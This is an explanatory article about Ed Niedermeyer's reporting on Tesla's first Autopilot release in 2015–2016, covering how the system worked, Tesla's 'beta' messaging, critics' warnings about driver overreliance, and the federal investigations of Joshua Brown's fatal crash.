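# Ed Niedermeyer's early reporting on Tesla's first Autopilot release, 2015 to 2016

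## What did Tesla release in October 2015, and how did drivers use it?

Edward Niedermeyer, an auto-industry writer and co-founder of the website Daily Kanban, became an early critic of Autopilot, the package of driver-assistance features that Tesla switched on in its customers' cars in October 2015. He criticized the expectation gap between what drivers think the system can do and what it can do. His case therefore depends a good deal on what Tesla released, what it told people and how drivers used it.

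Tesla announced the release on 14 October 2015 and sent it out as an over-the-air update, which installs new software wirelessly, without a visit to a workshop. Durbin (2015), in *Tesla's autopilot lets cars drive, change lanes themselves*, put the number of cars at around 60,000 worldwide. Owners in North America could get the update from that evening, but only those who had paid $2,500 got the full set of features. Quartz reported from the launch briefing that Tesla was still waiting for regulators' approval in Europe and Asia. Tesla did not need approval in the United States, as Splinter's *One of Tesla's beta testers has died* pointed out the following July.

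### How the system worked

According to Bowers (2015), in *Tesla introduces Autopilot Version 7.0*, Tesla had been building Autopilot's hardware into the Model S since October 2014: a forward radar, a forward-looking camera, twelve ultrasonic sensors that reach 16 feet around the car, and brakes that software can apply. A supplier, Mobileye, provided the vision chip, though Tesla insisted in its *Correction to article* (2015) that it had designed Autopilot itself. Older cars lacked the sensors, and Tesla could not add them afterwards.

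The main thing that version 7.0 of the software added was Autosteer, the feature that keeps the car in its lane by turning the steering wheel. Autosteer runs only on top of another feature, Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which looks after speed. The fullest account of how they fit together comes from a later crash investigation, the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes in the United States and makes recommendations but cannot order a recall.)

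The driver sets a cruising speed, which the car accepts above 18 mph, or at lower speeds if there is a vehicle in front. The cruise control holds that speed while the lane ahead is empty. Behind slower traffic, it brakes and keeps a following distance the driver has chosen, then speeds up when the lane clears. If the sensors detect lane markings, a grey steering-wheel icon appears on the instrument panel to show that Autosteer is available. The icon turns blue when the driver switches Autosteer on, and the software then steers between the lines. It also uses any vehicle directly ahead as a guide, according to *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), a report by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator that can order recalls. With Autosteer on, the driver can also use the turn signal to have the car change lanes.

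All this leaves the driver with little to do except watch the road, and the first Autopilot checked for that only indirectly, by measuring torque, or turning force, on the steering wheel. The weight of a driver's hands is enough to register, but force on the wheel is a poor measure of attention. A driver looking at a phone could pass the check by keeping one hand on the wheel, and someone watching the road with folded arms would eventually set off a warning.

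The warnings came in stages, starting with the words "Hold Steering Wheel" on the panel. NHTSA wrote in 2017 that a chime followed after 15 seconds, a more pronounced one sounded 10 seconds later, and the car began to slow gradually after another five seconds. If the driver still did nothing, the car would stop in its lane with the hazard lights flashing. Touching the wheel cancelled the warnings. The driver could then let go and start the sequence again, and the software at the time did not limit how often.

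The first warning could also take a long time to appear. The NTSB documented the intervals for version 7.1, which replaced 7.0 in early 2016. Above 45 mph, the driver could go hands-free for one to five minutes before seeing a message, and the wait was longer when the car was following another vehicle. At 45 mph or below, there was no hands-off warning except on sufficiently sharp curves.

Tesla was fairly open about the system's weaknesses. Quartz reported the company's warnings that rain, snow and fog would affect Autosteer, and that it was unreliable on sharp turns and where lane markings were faded, missing or ambiguous, as they often are at roadworks. The lane-change feature could not account for a car approaching fast from behind in the next lane, so drivers still had to check their blind spots.

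That autumn, the transport researcher David Levinson rode in a friend's Tesla and described the trip in Streets.mn's *Riding in a Tesla with AutoPilot (2015)*. The car did not stop for traffic lights or stop signs, and in city traffic it might follow the vehicle ahead through a red light. It pulled toward highway exits because the lane markings led that way. At one on-ramp, a Mercedes came alongside and neither sped up nor dropped back. The Tesla held its speed, and Levinson's friend had to accelerate out of the way. Levinson also reported that owners saw the software improve from week to week, with fewer attempts to take exits.

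In December 2015, Tesla published a correction dismissing a hacker's home-made self-driving car. The company wrote that making a machine-learning system 99% correct is relatively easy, but that making it 99.9999% correct, as it ultimately needs to be, is vastly harder. Tesla said the mistakes of a 99% correct system would be "highly problematic" at 70 mph. It was talking about full autonomy, whereas with Autopilot the driver was supposed to catch the software's mistakes.

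### Level 2

This division of labour is called Level 2 automation. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while the human must watch the road and remain responsible. Ars Technica (2015) placed Autopilot at Level 2 on the scale NHTSA used in 2015, which ran from 0 to 4. Korosec (2015), in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*, explained that at Level 0 the driver does everything, and at Level 4 the car handles all the safety-critical work for a whole trip. In 2016 NHTSA adopted a six-level scale from the engineering body SAE International, and Autopilot is Level 2 on that scale too. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control by itself counts as Level 1, and adding Autosteer makes it Level 2.

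The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3, where the job of monitoring the road passes from the driver to the car. The level doesn't depend on how well the car steers. A car that goes a thousand miles without a mistake is still Level 2 if its maker expects the driver to catch the next one. It is easy to lose sight of this, and even Levinson, who knew the field and carefully listed the system's failings, rated it "late Level 2, early Level 3".

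### What Tesla said, and what people heard

A public beta is software that a company releases to ordinary customers but still considers unfinished. Before the launch, Tesla had used the phrase for a smaller group. In June 2015, Musk told shareholders that Autopilot would go first to "early access customers, which is our public beta program", and that Tesla wanted to test the software exhaustively before releasing it (Fortune, 2015). By October, the term covered every customer who had a compatible car and had paid for the package.

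At the briefing that Quartz attended, Musk said "we explicitly describe" the update as a beta, and he asked for "great caution at this early stage". He told reporters on a conference call that "the software is very new" and that drivers would be liable for any crash. According to CarAdvice's *Tesla Model S software version 7 adds automated steering and lane changing*, the car would also display the beta label to the driver. Owners had to tick a box before they could use Autosteer for the first time. Tesla later said, as quoted by Splinter, that this meant acknowledging that the system was new technology and "still in a public beta phase".

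Tesla also gave its customers plain instructions and warnings. Sage's *Tesla Cautions Drivers Against Trusting Its New Autopilot System Too Much* quoted the instructions that "autosteer is a hands-on feature" and that hands must stay on the wheel at all times. In its blog post for the release, "Your Autopilot has arrived", Tesla called the driver "still responsible for, and ultimately in control of, the car", in a passage that GPS World reproduced. The owner's manual told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads. The NTSB later counted 16 warnings and 4 cautions in the 2016 manual's ten pages on driver assistance.

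But drivers could reasonably conclude from the same announcements that the hands-on rule was a temporary formality. In its blog post, Tesla compared Autopilot to the systems that airline pilots use in clear conditions, and said that it relieved drivers of "the most tedious and potentially dangerous aspects of road travel". Musk advised drivers to keep their hands on the wheel "just in case", and promised that "over time there will not be a need". He also said that when one car learns something, they all learn it, and that each driver is "effectively an expert trainer" for the system.

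Some people at the briefing seem to have come away with roughly that impression. Quartz wrote that the features would "occasionally require hands on the steering wheel", which did not match the instructions. Reporters on Tesla's test drives took their hands off the wheel and waited for the notice to light up. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla Motors goes 'no hands' with autopilot software* called the feature "no-hands cruise control", then explained that drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel. Popular Science's *Tesla Cars Become Autonomous Overnight* described owners waking up to cars that could suddenly drive themselves. Tesla did not write these headlines, though it did choose the name "Autopilot".

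Other people noticed the mismatch within days. *Tesla's new Autopilot* (2015), a post on the blog Stop and Move, collected "self-driving" headlines from the first week, argued that Tesla was setting expectations much higher than the car could meet, and warned that "someone is probably going to get killed". In MIT Technology Review's *Drivers Push Tesla's Autopilot Beyond Its Abilities* (2015), Alain Kornhauser, who directed Princeton's transportation program, said Tesla might have "hyped Autopilot a little bit too much". He worried that drivers cannot necessarily tell when the car goes from tracking well to being confused. Kornhauser drove a Mercedes with a very similar system, and the magazine noted that carmakers like Mercedes commonly called such technology assistive and avoided words like "automatic".

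Musk later gave a different account of the beta label. On 10 July 2016, after the first fatal Autopilot crash had become public, he wrote on Twitter that Tesla used the word "explicitly so that drivers don't get comfortable" and that this was "not beta software in the standard sense". CleanTechnica's *What Does Tesla Autopilot “Beta” Mean?* (2016) took this as a sign that Tesla was being responsible. On a press call shortly before the version 8.0 update that September, which Electrek transcribed, Musk again said that Tesla called the software beta "not because it is" but to reduce complacency. This is hard to reconcile with October 2015, when the reason he gave for caution was that the software was new. Perhaps he had both motives from the start, but only the newness of the software is on record from the launch. The difference matters because if the software was unfinished, Tesla was testing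 it on public roads with its customers at the wheel, whereas if it was finished, "beta" was a warning label, and the question is whether it kept drivers from becoming complacent.

### Early drives and videos

Ars Technica credited the site Fusion with discovering that owners were filming their Autopilot drives, including near misses. By 21 October, a week after the release, several technology publications had picked up the clips.

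*3 Tesla Autopilot Fails* (Crowe, 2015) describes three clips. In the most alarming, a Model S veers left across a double yellow line toward an oncoming car, and the driver wrenches it back. The driver wrote that he had begun ignoring the warning to hold the wheel "so that I could record the moment to share with friends". He guessed that the software had mistaken the oncoming car for one it should follow. In another clip, the driver leaves Autopilot on along an exit ramp. When the ramp turns left, the car appears to continue straight until he grabs the wheel. The last clip shows much the same thing on a road that bends right.

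In reply, Tesla spokesperson Khobi Brooklyn told MIT Technology Review that the company had been "very clear" it was building features to assist the driver, and that customers had learned what Autopilot did from the release notes, the manual and e-mails. This seems fair in the case of the double-yellow-line clip, since the driver had seen the warning and says so. The clip does show how a driver can know the rule and still stop following it after some uneventful miles.

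Misuse does not explain all the problems drivers reported. On 17 October an owner posted a warning on a Tesla forum, which Splinter later quoted, about a round trip of roughly 100 miles on Highway 287 in Texas. The owner wrote that at 70 mph there was "real danger" of Autosteer following a line into an exit or a turnaround, and that the car would crash unless the driver corrected it immediately. This owner liked the software in general and was using it on a highway. The following April another owner described two close calls in one day. In the first, the car did not slow for stopped traffic ahead until an alarm sounded and the driver braked hard. Many people who replied disagreed and said they found the system helpful.

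Autopilot also got good publicity. On 29 October, *Watch Tesla's autopilot stop an Uber driver's head-on collision* (Wieczner, 2015) described a video from Seattle. According to Motherboard's *Watch Tesla's Autopilot Save This Man from a Near Collision*, the driver, Jon Hall, was doing about 45 mph on State Route 99 when an oncoming car turned left across his path, and the Tesla stopped in time. Autopilot may not have stopped the car, though. Teslas of that period also had automatic emergency braking, which works whether or not Autopilot is on, and a viewer could easily confuse the two systems.

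Also in October, a team drove a Model S across the United States in about 57 hours, using Autopilot for much of the way, and Musk publicly congratulated them. A run like that encourages people to think the system can do the driving for days.

On 9 November, Snyder (2015), in *Watch This Person Do Something Very Dangerous With Tesla Autopilot*, described a 30-second clip of a Tesla moving down a Dutch highway, which a passenger appears to have filmed from the back seat. Nothing goes wrong in the clip. Fortune asked Tesla for comment and in the meantime quoted a spokesperson's earlier statement about the Seattle video, that safety was "a top priority at Tesla".

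In April 2016 Joshua Brown, an owner from Ohio, posted a video of his Tesla swerving clear of a truck that had moved into his lane on a highway. Brown credited Autopilot, and Musk shared the video on Twitter. Brown died the next month in a crash with Autopilot engaged. Splinter complained afterwards that people had misused the system from the moment it was available and "were congratulated for it by Elon Musk". That is too strong for Brown's clip, which shows a truck driver's mistake. But Musk did warn owners against trusting the system too much and then publicize drives that made it look trustworthy.

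### What version 7.1 restricted

Musk did object to some of the clips. In remarks that Electrek published, he said there had been "some fairly crazy videos on YouTube" and that Tesla would put "additional constraints" on when drivers could activate Autopilot. Before the release, Electrek had already found testers using Autosteer off the highway, and had suggested that Tesla use minimum speeds or "geo-fences" (boundaries tied to the car's position on a map) to confine it to highways.

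Tesla introduced the constraints in version 7.1, which it announced on 10 January 2016, according to Fortune's *Tesla Puts Curbs on Hands-Free Cars* (2016). The release notes, as reported by the Tesla news site Teslarati, restricted Autosteer on residential roads and on roads without a center divider. On these roads the car would go no more than 5 mph over the speed limit, and it would slow down by itself when it entered one. The NTSB found that the cap was 45 mph where the software could not detect a speed limit. HotHardware's *Tesla Puts Shackles On Ballyhooed Model S Autopilot Feature* added that cars would now slow for curves.

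The speed cap did not stop drivers from using Autosteer on roads it was not meant for. On State Road 24 in Florida, an undivided two-lane road with a 60 mph limit, the software would still steer the car at 65. The manual said that Autosteer was for highways where vehicles enter and leave by ramps, but the software did not enforce this. Both the NTSB and NHTSA found that drivers could switch the system on regardless of the type of road. On divided roads that the software classed as "preferred", the car could go up to 90 mph, even if other traffic could turn across its path. Version 7.1 also still let drivers take their hands off the wheel for minutes at a time. Musk, meanwhile, was praising the system more than he had in October. Electrek covered his press call for the release in *Tesla's Autopilot is now better than humans at highway driving*.

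## What did Niedermeyer write about the release, and when?

Niedermeyer's background was in covering the business side of the car industry. He started in 2008 at The Truth About Cars, a blog he later edited. Simon & Schuster's biography, *Edward Niedermeyer*, describes him as a leading chronicler and critic of the General Motors and Chrysler bailouts. By 2015 he had left the blog and co-founded Daily Kanban. He also wrote regularly for Bloomberg View, Bloomberg's opinion section, and worked as a freelance industry analyst, according to Quartz's *Edward Niedermeyer*.

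Niedermeyer's interest in Tesla predated Autopilot. In Current Affairs' *Exposing the Fraudulence of Elon Musk and Tesla* (2022), he recalled growing curious about a station in California's Central Valley where Tesla said it would swap a car's empty battery for a full one. He went there on Memorial Day weekend in 2015 and found the station closed, with long lines of drivers waiting to charge and Tesla running extra chargers off diesel generators. Tesla's handling of his questions persuaded him that there was more to find. If he remembers this correctly, he already distrusted Tesla's announcements when Autopilot came out that October. That distrust was a reason to examine the release closely, though Tesla's defenders could cite it as evidence of bias.

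### The published record

A search found no accessible articles by Niedermeyer about Autopilot from before the crash of 7 May 2016, though he may have written some.

Between the crash and 30 June, when the public learned of it, Niedermeyer published a major story about Tesla's suspensions rather than Autopilot. An owner had written on a forum that the front suspension of his 2013 Model S, with 70,000 miles on it, had come apart at fairly low speed. Daily Kanban reported in early June that Tesla had offered to pay half of the $3,100 repair bill if the owner signed a "Goodwill Agreement" and kept the incident confidential. Niedermeyer argued that such agreements could deter owners from reporting defects to NHTSA, and he found two similar cases, including a buyer who alleged a $150,000 penalty for talking. NHTSA then told the site that it was examining the suspension and had already told Tesla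 that any language implying owners should not contact the agency was "unacceptable". This supported his reporting on the agreements but left open whether the suspension was defective. On 9 June Tesla replied with a blog post, "A Grain of Salt", which called the story fabricated and suggested that he might be betting against Tesla's shares. The company also wondered whether he was out "to set a world record for ax-grinding", a line that Current Affairs later quoted. Online harassment followed. When Brown's death became public three weeks later, Tesla's supporters already had a reason to dismiss anything Niedermeyer wrote about Autopilot.

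Niedermeyer may also have written an article that The Daily Beast ran in the summer of 2016, soon after the news of Brown's death. He wrote for the site, but his authorship of this article is unconfirmed. Most of the article attacks Tesla's safety statistics. It also recounts Musk's promises in 2013 that Autopilot would handle 90 percent of miles driven by 2016, and in mid-2014 that it would manage all freeway driving "from onramp to exit" within a year. Tesla had done neither. The article accuses Tesla of blaming its "faithful beta testers" when something went wrong. It gives the example of an owner who learned after a crash that she was at fault because she had switched Autopilot off by braking. She complained that Tesla would have faulted her for not paying attention if she had not braked.

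The strongest evidence is a signed column in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, *The only thing on autopilot at Tesla is hype*. It discusses hardware that Tesla announced on Wednesday 19 October 2016. Niedermeyer wrote that the launch was "last week", so the column dates from the following week. Brown's death had been public for almost four months by then, so anyone writing about Autopilot knew the risks.

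### The October 2016 column

The occasion was Autopilot 2.0, a new set of sensors and computers that Tesla said it would build into every car from then on. Tesla promised the hardware was capable of "the highest levels of autonomy". As proof, it released a short, edited video of a car navigating the area around Tesla's headquarters, near Stanford University.

Niedermeyer was more generous about the technology than his headline suggests. He called the system "deeply impressive", though he added that graduate students' projects could also get around the Stanford campus. He thought the new hardware was valuable mainly for the data it could collect. Other companies extrapolated from small test fleets, whereas Tesla could collect detailed records from every car it sold, on ordinary roads in all sorts of conditions. New federal guidelines called for this kind of detail, and he thought no competitor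 was as well placed to supply it. He wrote that Autopilot 2.0 would have been an "unambiguously good" development if Tesla had presented it as one more step toward autonomy.

But Tesla called it "full self-driving hardware". It said that the technology would drive a car across the country without human help, and hinted that owners would be able to rent out their cars as driverless taxis. Tesla's website noted that many of these features still needed validation and regulatory approval, but Niedermeyer thought this caveat "was lost in the hype". He thought Tesla was repeating its mistake of October 2015 by opening up the expectation gap again. He wrote that this gap, "not technical failures of the system itself", mattered most to regulators and critics.

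He did not number his steps, and he left some of them implicit, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Autopilot drives well enough to impress people, but it still needs a driver who watches the road and steps in.
2. Owners get their idea of what it can do from Tesla's publicity more than from the caveats.
3. An owner who overestimates the system watches the road less.
4. Sooner or later the car meets something it cannot handle, and an owner who isn't watching won't catch the mistake.

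Overstated publicity is therefore dangerous even when the software performs exactly as its engineers intended, and Tesla could reduce the danger without changing the code. For this reason, Niedermeyer recommended that Tesla scale back its public statements and sales strategy until they reflected only what each update could do.

Tesla would have agreed that Autopilot needs a watchful driver, since its own instructions said so. The column's argument depends mostly on its claims about what owners believe and how those beliefs affect their attention, but it offers little evidence for them. Niedermeyer pointed to a DVD player in the wreckage of Brown's car, which many people took as a sign that Brown trusted the car to drive itself, but it is weak evidence of what he believed. The Daily Beast had better evidence, since Brown himself had called Autopilot "autonomous" in the description of the video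 that Musk shared. Even so, a driver can use the word loosely and still watch the road. A driver can also ignore the rules without any false belief, like the owner who kept filming through the hands-on warning.

Niedermeyer also wrote in the column that "several" customers had died with Autopilot on over the previous 12 months, which was wrong or at least went beyond the evidence. In October 2016 only Brown's death was an established case. The other possible case was a 23-year-old man whose Model S had hit a road sweeper on a highway south of Beijing that January. *Musk's Math* (2016), published that same month by Niedermeyer's old blog, The Truth About Cars, was more careful and counted the Chinese death only on the assumption that Autopilot was at fault. Safety Research & Strategies' *Autonomous Vehicles*, a critical article from early 2017, accepted the Chinese case and still counted only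 two deaths. The mistake doesn't affect the column's argument, but it is awkward because the column accuses Tesla of exaggerating.

Niedermeyer closed with Tesla's motives, writing that the "simplest explanation" was that Tesla gained prestige by suggesting its current cars were already autonomous. He added that Tesla had cut prices over the previous quarter to meet its delivery target, and that a promise of full autonomy would make every older Tesla look obsolete to the people most eager to buy a new one. This account is plausible and fits a writer who had spent years covering car companies' finances. But he offered no documents or inside sources for it, and the argument about driver expectations is just as strong if Musk sincerely believed everything he said.

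### Critics who spoke before the crash

Others had made the central complaint a year earlier, including Stop and Move in the first days after the release. On 25 October 2015, The Next Web's *Tesla's autopilot was too risky to be a simple software update* blamed Tesla for drivers treating their cars as self-driving. The article granted that Musk and the release notes may have been clear about the intended use, but argued that Tesla should have warned drivers much more strongly because it was selling to early adopters and had a chief executive famous for moonshots.

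Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies self-driving vehicles, was more concerned with what would happen after an accident. In Stanford CIS's *Obviously Drivers Are Already Abusing Tesla's Autopilot*, he said that companies can get away with a lot in a legal gray area until something bad happens, and then regulators step in and the gray area shrinks. He thought this explained why more cautious carmakers had been slow to release similar technology. Nobody had settled who would be liable, and a tragedy, especially one that killed a bystander, could turn the public against automation and badly weaken the argument that it makes driving safer. Niedermeyer ended his column with a similar concern, calling Tesla the greatest threat to the "lifesaving promise" of self-driving cars. But Smith's point applies to any company that moves early, even one that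 describes its product accurately.

Don Norman, who directed the Design Lab at the University of California, San Diego, had a more basic objection. "Tesla is being reckless," he told Chunka Mui for a Forbes article in April 2016, which Insurance Thought Leadership also carries. He argued that "mostly-but-not-quite-fully-automated" systems are the most dangerous kind, because the more reliable a system is, the less likely its driver is to respond in time when it fails. Studies of airline pilots had found the same thing: "When there is little to do, attention wanders." Norman thought drivers were worse off than pilots, who have thorough training, plenty of empty sky around them and several minutes to respond, while a driver may have a few seconds.

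Norman answered a few complaints about the article on his own website, in *Is Tesla Racing Recklessly Towards Driverless Cars?* He wrote that he had tried Autopilot himself and had published several articles arguing that imperfect automation can be a lot safer than imperfect human drivers. But he warned against trusting people who try the new features and "gush rhapsodic". A person can already drive a million miles without incident, so a good experience over a few thousand miles is very little evidence that the features are safe. Americans drive more than two trillion miles a year, so one accident per million miles would mean over two million accidents. *Essays & Articles*, the index of his site, dates the post to 23 April 2016, two weeks before Brown's crash. The underlying idea was much older, and Norman's index points readers to Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of automation" as the classic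 on the subject.

Norman and Niedermeyer both expected drivers to stop paying attention, but they disagree about why, which affects what Tesla should have done. Niedermeyer's column says drivers look away because they believe the car can do more than it can, in which case accurate publicity should help a great deal. Norman thinks even a driver who understands the system perfectly will drift off, because people are bad at watching a machine that rarely errs. Better publicity would then help only a little, and improving the software without making it fully autonomous could make matters worse. Both could be partly right, since a driver might start out careful, get bored after some uneventful weeks, and then take Tesla's publicity as a reason not to worry about their inattention.

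Niedermeyer was not the first to describe the expectation gap, and others had more research behind them, but he added the commercial side. Norman thought Tesla had "no understanding of how real drivers operate", which makes the problem one of ignorance. Niedermeyer accused Tesla of profiting from the misunderstanding, and he did so when the company was widening its promises five months after a fatal crash.

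Tesla's supplier Mobileye may also have warned the company privately. In September 2016 Mobileye wrote in a securities filing that Musk had assured its executives that drivers would have to keep their hands on the wheel. According to Reuters' *Mobileye Says It Warned Tesla Against Enabling 'Hands-Free' Driving* (2016), Mobileye said that Tesla then allowed hands-free driving over its objections. This is only Mobileye's account, but if it is accurate, Norman's explanation looks less likely, since Tesla had heard the objection from its own supplier.

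### Replies from Musk and Templeton

In July, Fortune (2016) criticized Tesla and Musk for becoming defensive after Brown's death instead of reconsidering how they presented the technology and who could use it. Around the October launch, Musk went further and told the press that by writing a negative article "you effectively dissuade people from using an autonomous vehicle, you're killing people". He was addressing journalists in general. Niedermeyer quoted and answered the remark in his column, which appeared afterward.

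Musk was right that if a technology saves lives, an article that frightens people away from it may lead to deaths. Niedermeyer accepted that human drivers are extremely dangerous and that autonomous cars could save lives. But in October 2016 Tesla was selling a driver-assistance system, not an autonomous vehicle, and the critics Niedermeyer had in mind were warning people not to confuse the two. A reader who took that advice could keep using Autopilot and would simply watch the road more. Niedermeyer wrote only that the coverage of Brown's death "may" have saved lives, but he had no more evidence for this than Musk had for the opposite.

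Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars on his blog, Brad Ideas, had considered the wider dispute by 5 July, within days of the news about Brown. He did not mention Niedermeyer. *Should Tesla disable your Autopilot if you're not diligent?* described two common views. One was that Tesla was using its customers as guinea pigs for a primitive self-driving system, and the other was that it had built a superior driver-assistance system and given clear warnings that customers should have heeded. "Neither is quite right," Templeton wrote. Relying on warnings is a problem because an over-trusting driver also endangers everyone else on the road, and they never agreed to the risk. Brown's car hit a truck, but it could have hit another car or a pedestrian.

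Templeton was more sympathetic to Tesla about testing. He thought Tesla would say that it had tested the software before releasing it, and that the software was as safe as similar products with an alert driver. He also saw a benefit in having many customers on the road. Google's paid test drivers had covered 1.6 million miles. By his figures, human drivers have about one fatality every 83 million miles, so a fleet of Google's size could run for decades without showing whether it was safer than people. Niedermeyer praised Tesla's road data for much the same reason.

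They differed more on remedies. Templeton wanted Tesla to point a camera at the driver's eyes and to switch Autopilot off, eventually for good, for people who kept looking away. He also suggested that the car make small, safe mistakes on purpose, such as drifting slightly toward an empty lane, to check whether the driver corrected them. He also proposed offering the feature only to people who had completed some training or passed a test. None of these measures depends on Tesla's advertising, and they would help even if Norman is right about attention. Templeton admitted that they would annoy customers, because many had bought Autopilot in the hope of not having to be so diligent.

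His diagnosis, though, was close to Niedermeyer's. In *Understanding the huge gulf between the Tesla Autopilot and a real robocar*, a Brad Ideas post also written after the crash became public, he argued that Autopilot had performed as specified when it failed to detect the truck. He wrote that the big issue was that the system had become good enough for people to mistake it for a self-driving car.

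### How he told the story later

Niedermeyer and his site, Daily Kanban, returned to the subject many times. In 2017, the site called "inconsistent company communication" the heart of all of Autopilot's problems and argued that Tesla had deliberately blended several separate functions to resemble a self-driving car. Niedermeyer's book about the company, *Ludicrous*, came out in 2019. In the 2022 Current Affairs interview, he said the book documented a cycle in which Tesla kept making new promises to fund the old ones.

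In the interview, Niedermeyer also made a much broader case against Autopilot than in the 2016 column. He said that Google had tested a similar highway system in 2012, found that people inevitably got distracted, and decided not to release it. He believes Musk saw an opening and went ahead with the product Google had rejected. Citing Wall Street Journal reporting, he added that Tesla employees had wanted better driver monitoring and that Musk refused because of the cost. By 2022 he had also adopted Norman's point about attention, saying that supervising automation is a different task from driving and that anyone who does it for long enough will become inattentive, however good a driver they are. He kept the argument about publicity as well, citing a study in which two groups used the same system under different names and the group that thought of it as self-driving used it less safely.

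All of this is recollection, and some of it is inference about what Musk was thinking, so it cannot show what Niedermeyer argued in 2015 or 2016. His memory of his own part is not fully reliable either. In *One Company, One Beat*, a set of interviews that the Columbia Journalism Review published in June 2026, he said that Tesla had attacked him in a blog post over his battery-swap reporting, and that an anonymous source had told him Musk drafted it. But the June 2016 post was a response to the suspension story.

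## Did the investigations of the Joshua Brown crash bear him out?

When Niedermeyer wrote his October 2016 column, neither federal agency had finished investigating Brown's death. NHTSA closed its inquiry the following January, and the NTSB adopted its report in September 2017. The investigators largely supported Niedermeyer on the danger of inattentive drivers, but they said much less about whether Tesla's publicity made drivers inattentive.

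### The crash

On Saturday 7 May 2016, Brown finished a job in Cedar Key, Florida, and set off for the next one in North Carolina. The NTSB reconstructed the drive from data that Tesla downloaded from the car. The drive lasted 41 minutes, and Autopilot was on for 37 of them. Brown began on State Road 24, then turned east onto US Highway 27A.

Near Williston, US-27A has two lanes in each direction and a median about 60 feet wide. Side roads and driveways join it directly, so traffic can turn across it. The afternoon was clear and the road was dry. At 4:36 p.m. a westbound truck pulling a refrigerated trailer turned left across the eastbound lanes, toward a side road. Brown's car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph, in a 65 mph zone, and went underneath. The impact sheared off the roof and killed him. The car continued for about 910 feet, through two wire fences and into a utility pole, and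 stopped in a front yard. The truck driver was unhurt.

Neither Brown nor the car braked. Brown's last action was to set the cruising speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact. The road crests 1,132 feet before the intersection. The car covered that distance in 10.4 seconds, which the NTSB gave as the most time the two drivers could have had to see and respond to each other. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the closing report of its inquiry, estimated that the truck should have been visible to Brown for at least seven seconds. A witness behind the truck saw the Tesla come over the crest before the truck began to turn, so the danger may have been obvious to Brown for less than the full ten seconds. But even seven seconds is a long time not to react; in most of the other crashes NHTSA reviewed, the driver had less than three.

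Tesla said in a statement on 30 June that neither Autopilot nor Brown noticed the trailer's white side "against a brightly lit sky". CleanTechnica's *1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles (Updates)* (2016) reprints the statement in full. The witness, however, told the NTSB that glare was not a problem, and the sun was high and behind the car. There is also a simpler explanation for the software's failure, which is that neither the camera nor the radar was meant to catch the side of a trailer crossing the road. The emergency braking needed both to agree on a target, but the camera's chip recognized vehicles from a large set of images of their rear ends, and Tesla had designed the radar to detect vehicles traveling in the same direction as the car. The NTSB found no record that the car had detected the truck.

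While Autopilot was on, the car detected Brown's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. The panel displayed a warning to hold the wheel seven times, and six of those times he waited until the first chime. The second, louder chime never sounded. At one point the car didn't detect his hands for nearly six minutes. Since the sensor measured only force on the wheel, the 25 seconds don't show how long he spent watching the road. They do suggest that he knew the car required his hands on the wheel and how little he had to do to meet that requirement.

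### The DVD player

Niedermeyer's column mentioned a DVD player in the wreckage, and Reuters (2016) reported on 1 July that the Florida Highway Patrol had confirmed there was one. The truck driver's lawyer said a witness had told his investigators that the player was showing a Harry Potter film after the crash, but the lawyer couldn't verify this.

Other witnesses disagreed about whether a film was playing. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Was driver killed in autopilot crash watching a 'Harry Potter' movie?*, the owner of the property where the car stopped said a trooper had told him that the film was showing. Another man, who said he reached the car before the first trooper, insisted that "there was no movie playing". NDTV reported that a Highway Patrol sergeant, Kim Montes, later said that neither the player nor a laptop in the car was running after the crash, but that investigators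 could not determine whether Brown had been using either when the car crashed.

The finished investigations did not settle the question. Jalopnik's *No Evidence Driver In Fatal Tesla Crash Was Watching A DVD* relayed The Verge's finding that the Highway Patrol's 179-page file contained no evidence that Brown was watching a film. The NTSB examined Brown's phone, two laptops and several other devices and found no sign that any had been in use, though damage made the results for the phone and one laptop inconclusive. Its account of the devices does not mention a DVD player. Reuters' *Tesla Driver in Fatal ‘Autopilot’ Crash Got Numerous Warnings, Officials Say* (2017) quotes the Brown family's lawyer, Jack Landskroner, calling the film story "unequivocally false", a claim that goes further than the evidence.

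### What the two agencies concluded

NHTSA's investigation covered 43,781 cars and did not identify a safety defect, or any incident in which the systems had failed to work as designed. None of the dozen carmakers NHTSA surveyed had designed automatic braking to handle crossing traffic in models up to 2016. When NHTSA tested a Model S and a Mercedes on a track, neither responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing its path. The agency also found that Tesla had considered how drivers might misuse Autopilot, including by falling asleep, and judged that Tesla's precautions appeared to have dealt with any unreasonable risk. It noted that the September 2016 update, version 8.0, would switch Autopilot off for the rest of a drive if the driver failed to respond adequately to the warnings. However, NHTSA wrote that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

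The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It also faulted Autopilot's design for letting Brown disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. It noted that Brown had been able to use Autopilot on US-27A, which is not a limited-access road, and called steering-wheel torque a poor way to judge a driver's engagement. At the hearing, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said, "System safeguards were lacking" (Reuters, *Tesla’s Autopilot Played a ‘Major Role’ in Fatal 2016 Crash*, 2017).

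These conclusions are largely compatible, because a car can work as designed while its design makes it easy for the driver to stop paying attention. NHTSA itself called distractions of more than seven seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable", and wrote that manufacturers have a responsibility to design for inattentive drivers. The disagreement was over whether Tesla had done enough. The NTSB pointed out that after the update, drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

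Both agencies confirmed Niedermeyer's starting point, that Autopilot needs a driver who watches the road. NHTSA found no defect, but this does not weaken his argument and may even support it, since he had written that technical failures were not what mattered most. The crash is a clear example of the last step in his argument, in which the car meets something it can't handle and the driver does not intervene.

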